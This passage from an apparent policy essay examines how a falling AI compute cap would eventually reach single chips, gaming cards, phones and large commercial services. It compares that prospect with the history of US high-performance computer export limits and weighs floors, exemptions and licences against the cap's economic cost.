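| Fishing power, Eigaard and colleagues | 3.2% | 22 years | 12 years |
| Fishing power, Northern Prawn Fishery | 3.6% | 20 years | 11 years |
| Compute efficiency, cap on performed operations | Twofold | 12 months | 6 months |
| Compute efficiency, cap on rated throughput | Threefold | 7.6 months | 4 months |

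When creep is slow, misjudging its rate causes only a small error over a few years. A fisheries manager who assumes 2% a year when the true rate is 4% is off by about 10% after five years, compared with the 13-fold error in the example of a scheduled compute cap. The Northern Prawn Fishery assesses its tiger prawns every two years, during which fishing power grows by about 7% at its long-term rate. If compute efficiency grew threefold a year, it would rise ninefold in that time.

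Fisheries managers can also survey the stock, so that their estimate of it doesn't depend on how well they have measured creep. Catch rates from fishing boats are a poor substitute. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022), in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, found that better fishing methods had hidden a century-long decline. Independent surveys avoid this bias but need money and ships. The Northern Prawn Fishery had to postpone its July 2026 survey to 2027 because the usual boats weren't available.

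Overfishing usually shows up as a shrinking stock while managers still have time to cut effort, as they did with tiger prawns. A compute regulator has no equivalent stock to survey. It can test models' efficiency and capability, but those tests don't show whether the cap still prevents the harm it was meant to prevent. The regulator might get no comparable warning that the cap has become too loose before someone builds a dangerous system.

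## When a falling cap reaches ordinary services and personal devices

A cap that falls fast enough to offset efficiency gains eventually drops below the speed of a single chip. If regulators cut Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s threefold each year, it reaches 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100, after ten and a half years. With tenfold cuts, it takes five years. If the cuts have matched efficiency gains, one chip can by then do what 100,000 could do at the start, so a regulator couldn't dismiss it as harmless.

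### Chips, graphics cards and phones

The time until a cap meets a given device is:

**years = log (starting cap ÷ device's speed) ÷ log (yearly cut)**

Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, at about 2.1×10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Apple rated the AI circuits in its 2023 phone chip, the A17 Pro, at 35 trillion operations per second without stating the precision. If those are 8-bit operations, as is usual for phones, the 16-bit rate is probably about half that.

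| Device | 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | Cap cut twofold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10^15 | 16.6 years | 10.5 years | 5.0 years |
| RTX 5090 | 2.1×10^14 | 18.9 years | 11.9 years | 5.7 years |
| A17 Pro phone chip | About 1.8×10^13 | 22 years | 14 years | 6.8 years |

These times assume that devices don't get faster. If gaming cards become 30% faster each year, a cap cut threefold a year reaches them after 9.6 years instead of 11.9. The choice of precision matters about as much. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, 16 times the figure in the table, because it counts 4-bit operations and assumes that software can skip half of them. If a law used the advertised number, the cap would reach the card after 9.4 years. Aguirre counts one of Nvidia's newer B200s as ten H100s, which fits a comparison of the B200's 4-bit rating with the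 H100's 16-bit rating.

Other duties would apply to small machines sooner than the cap would. Aguirre's reporting requirement starts at 10^18 FLOP/s. If that threshold fell at the same rate as the cap, the owner of a single H100 would have to file reports after 6.3 years, and the owner of an RTX 5090 after 7.7 years.

A cap on performed operations would take much longer to affect people at home. The small model gpt-oss-20b performs about 7×10^11 FLOP/s when writing 100 tokens per second. If the cap halved every year, the best estimate for this kind of limit, it would take 27 years to fall that low. But the card running the model works at close to full speed for a few seconds whenever the model reads a long document, so the law would have to specify an averaging period.

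Enforcement also changes once the cap drops below the computing rate of one chip. Aguirre's lists of permitted connections limit the size of a cluster, but a chip working alone needs no connections, so only a meter or speed limit inside the chip would help. Aguirre calls the plan minimally invasive because it places requirements on only a few large companies, but with a cap this low the requirements would reach beyond those companies.

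### Frontier models at home

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Epoch AI's underlying analysis puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500. It cautions that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

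The evidence for phones is weaker. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's free model Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on a phone, 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He estimates that the number of parameters needed for GPT-4o's score on the programming test HumanEval fell 450-fold in that time. That is a factor of about 24 a year, twice the rate of the densing law, which probably overstates the trend already. The estimate also depends on the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't published, and on one old test. A phone model can match GPT-4o on short programming exercises and still store far fewer facts.

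Epoch AI concludes that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because billions of people could run such models on a personal computer. Many fewer people actually install them, but access is what matters for a cap. A rule that binds only data centres would leave a growing share of the capabilities it restricts available on home computers.

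### The compute rate of a commercial service

Large services are far closer to the cap than personal devices. Google announced in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion (1.3×10^15) tokens a month across its products, or about 500 million per second. If each token took 2×10^11 FLOP, as in a model with 100 billion active parameters, the total would be about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's cap. The true figure was probably lower, because smaller models handle much of this traffic and some of the input is read from storage instead of being recomputed. For a model with 10 billion active parameters, the total would be about 10^19 FLOP/s.

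Spending gives a second estimate. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. If an H100 equivalent costs $2 an hour, that pays for roughly 2.3 million of them. If half of those serve customers, their rated throughput is about 10^21 FLOP/s, and at 12% utilisation they perform a little over 10^20 FLOP/s.

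Whether such a service breaks the law depends almost entirely on what the law treats as one system.

| What counts as one system | FLOP/s | When a cap cut threefold a year reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| One user's conversation, at 50 tokens per second | 10^13, performed | 14.7 years |
| One copy of a model on eight H100s, shared by many users | 8×10^15, rated | 8.6 years |
| One model handling all of Google's 2025 traffic | 10^19 to 10^20, performed | Within 2.1 years |
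| A data centre with 100,000 H100s | 10^20, rated | At once |

Each choice of what the cap applies to has a weakness. If it applies to a data centre, an operator can build several smaller ones. If it applies to all use of one model, a popular but weak chatbot hits the limit before a dangerous system with few users does, and a company can get a second allowance by training a nearly identical model. If it applies to each conversation, ordinary chat stays under the limit for many years, and Aguirre's formal definition would still treat a million agents that exchange results as one system. This last option comes closest to covering what he wants to prevent, but inspectors would have to know which conversations influence each other, and they can't learn that by counting chips.

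### Export controls on fast computers

A US limit on computing speed has already come to cover ordinary machines. During and after the Cold War, the United States required licences to export powerful computers, and from the early 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits for Congress. The figures below are the limits from 1996 onward for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

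| Year | Licence needed above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, nearly doubling every year. By 2004, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, many times the 1992 limit, so that limit would have covered all of them.

The reasoning behind the increases came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a workable limit has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed below which a government can't realistically stop computers from spreading, because they are small, cheap and sold in large numbers through many dealers. The upper bound is the speed at which the first military uses worth denying to others become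 possible. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to pass 7,500 by 1997 and 16,000 before 2000. The important military uses clustered at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so by their forecast the gap between the bounds would close within a few years.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. In 2000 GAO added that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the government used to justify its latest increase.

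In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 ran at about 2,700 MTOPS, above the 2,000 at which special export rules began. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* recalls how Apple advertised it as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. The rules were less strict than a ban. Witnesses at an October 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), explained that a seller had to notify the government and wait ten days, and needed a licence only if an agency objected or the buyer was military. But companies that sold through chains of distributors couldn't name the final buyer, so some lost sales or slowed their machines to stay under the limit.

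At the same hearing, William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge, reported that companies had filed about 2,500 notices since early 1998, of which agencies objected to 205 and denied nine. He thought the process worked at that volume but would fail at hundreds of notices a week. The law also required officials to visit every exported machine, and they had made 104 of the 390 visits due for one year. Earlier that day, Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that tracks nuclear exports, had defended the existing limit. He testified that companies were filing only three or four notices a day, and that a higher limit would send at least 100 American computers to weapons sites. He also pointed out that the industry had wrongly predicted in 1995 that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be common by 1997.

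Reinsch's side won. The government set the new limit of 12,300 MTOPS by multiplying the speed of one Pentium III chip by eight, because it judged that it couldn't control machines with eight processors or fewer. It had just raised its limit for single chips from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS on similar grounds (Department of Commerce, 1999). It then reviewed the limits every six months, and justified another increase by citing American competitiveness and rapid progress in microprocessors (Federal Register, 2000).

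GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had got around even the higher limits by linking uncontrolled machines into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, and it judged the system ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only high-precision arithmetic, partly because short, low-precision operations had become common in cheap chips and inflated their MTOPS scores. AI now runs mostly on low-precision operations. An RTX 5090 does so little 64-bit arithmetic that it would still fall below the 2006 limit.

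Applying the eight-processor rule to AI gives a lower bound of eight RTX 5090s, or 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s. A cap cut to a third of its level each year reaches that bound after ten years, or after about eight if the cards become 30% faster each year.

The most important difference between an export limit and a compute cap is what each protects. An export limit protects a lead, so the United States could raise it and still keep faster machines for itself. A compute cap is meant to hold AI capability to a fixed level, so every increase gives up some of that protection. Efficiency gains also keep pushing the right cap down while ordinary hardware gets faster. Export officials had to deal only with the faster hardware.

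### Floors, exemptions and licences

The simplest way to avoid the collision is a floor, a level below which the cap never falls. With a floor at 10^15 FLOP/s, nobody would need permission to use one H100. But once the cap reached the floor, efficiency gains would start to loosen it again. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then a little over six years later a system at the floor could do about 1,000 times as much as the law first allowed. A floor would also give people a reason to link many small machines, as happened with the 70,000-MTOPS clusters. Slow home connections make it hard to run one large model that way, but agents that work separately and exchange short messages need little bandwidth. A floor for single devices would therefore need a separate limit on how many of them may work together.

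Exemptions for narrow systems would protect services such as weather forecasting and medical imaging. Aguirre proposes lighter liability for AI that is small, weak, narrow or passive, but doesn't exempt it from the cap. Few narrow systems would need an exemption in the early years. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Later, as the cap fell, almost all of them would need one. Exemptions would give up the cap's main advantage, which is that inspectors can count operations without judging what a program does. The count doesn't show whether a program is a protein model, a chatbot or a video game. Exempting passive systems is riskier still because, as Aguirre warns, it may be hard to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

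Licences would let approved operators exceed the cap, and a regulator could require safety measures in return. They suit data centres, which are large and few, but not personal devices. Reinsch's office struggled with a few thousand computers, whereas tens of millions of people own gaming cards. Licences also make a fixed limit negotiable, and the companies with the most at stake will lobby hardest. The cap would then mainly restrict those who can't get a licence. Some lawmakers may want that, but it is a different policy from a fixed cap.

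A government could instead leave existing devices alone and require limits only in new chips. Data centres would switch to the new chips fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months, and at that pace today's chips would make up about 8% of the total after three years. But if efficiency triples each year, each old chip could do 27 times as much work by then. Gaming cards stay in use for many years, and owners would have a reason to keep unrestricted ones running. The government would therefore have no control over the machines that inspectors would find hardest to locate.

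None of these measures is enough alone. The most workable combination is probably a floor that lawmakers announce at the start, a limit on linking devices above it, and licences for large sites. This would protect personal use and keep the number of inspections manageable, but it would also let single machines become steadily more capable.

### Whether the policy could survive the cost

Aguirre argues that the economic cost is acceptable. He expects an industry built on controllable tools to remain enormous, with companies working to improve and specialise smaller systems. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4-generation models could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth if people learned to use them fully. Aguirre admits that some medical advances would come later and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks humanity can wait for benefits it can't yet get safely.

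The arithmetic partly supports him, because under a well-calibrated cap an operator at the limit can do as much work every year as in the first, though no more. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. If efficiency also triples, the company could do 12 times as much work after a year without a cap, while a single system held at the cap could do no more than before. Customers would still have the service, but they would see rising prices, waiting lists, or both.

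Opponents can point out that the export limits were much milder than a cap on AI compute, and officials still raised them five times between 1993 and 2000, even though the government regarded them as a matter of national security. The limits affected only sales to some countries, in a market that Milhollin put at 5% of industry revenue. Reinsch told Congress that export revenue paid for the research that kept the American military ahead, so strict limits would harm the security they were meant to protect. AI companies could make the same argument about a cap, with far more money involved. A limit that reached home computers would also give millions of voters a personal reason to oppose it.

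Export controls survived such a collision because officials narrowed them to machines they could realistically track. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the underlying law, and the United States still controls exports of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), aimed not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". Officials would probably narrow a compute cap in the same way, to a limit on large data centres.

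That may be enough for Aguirre, who defends caps mainly as a way to gain time and expects them to become harder to maintain over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper. With threefold cuts, governments have eight to ten years before the cap reaches machines they can't control. If efficiency improves fast enough to require tenfold cuts, they have less than five years.
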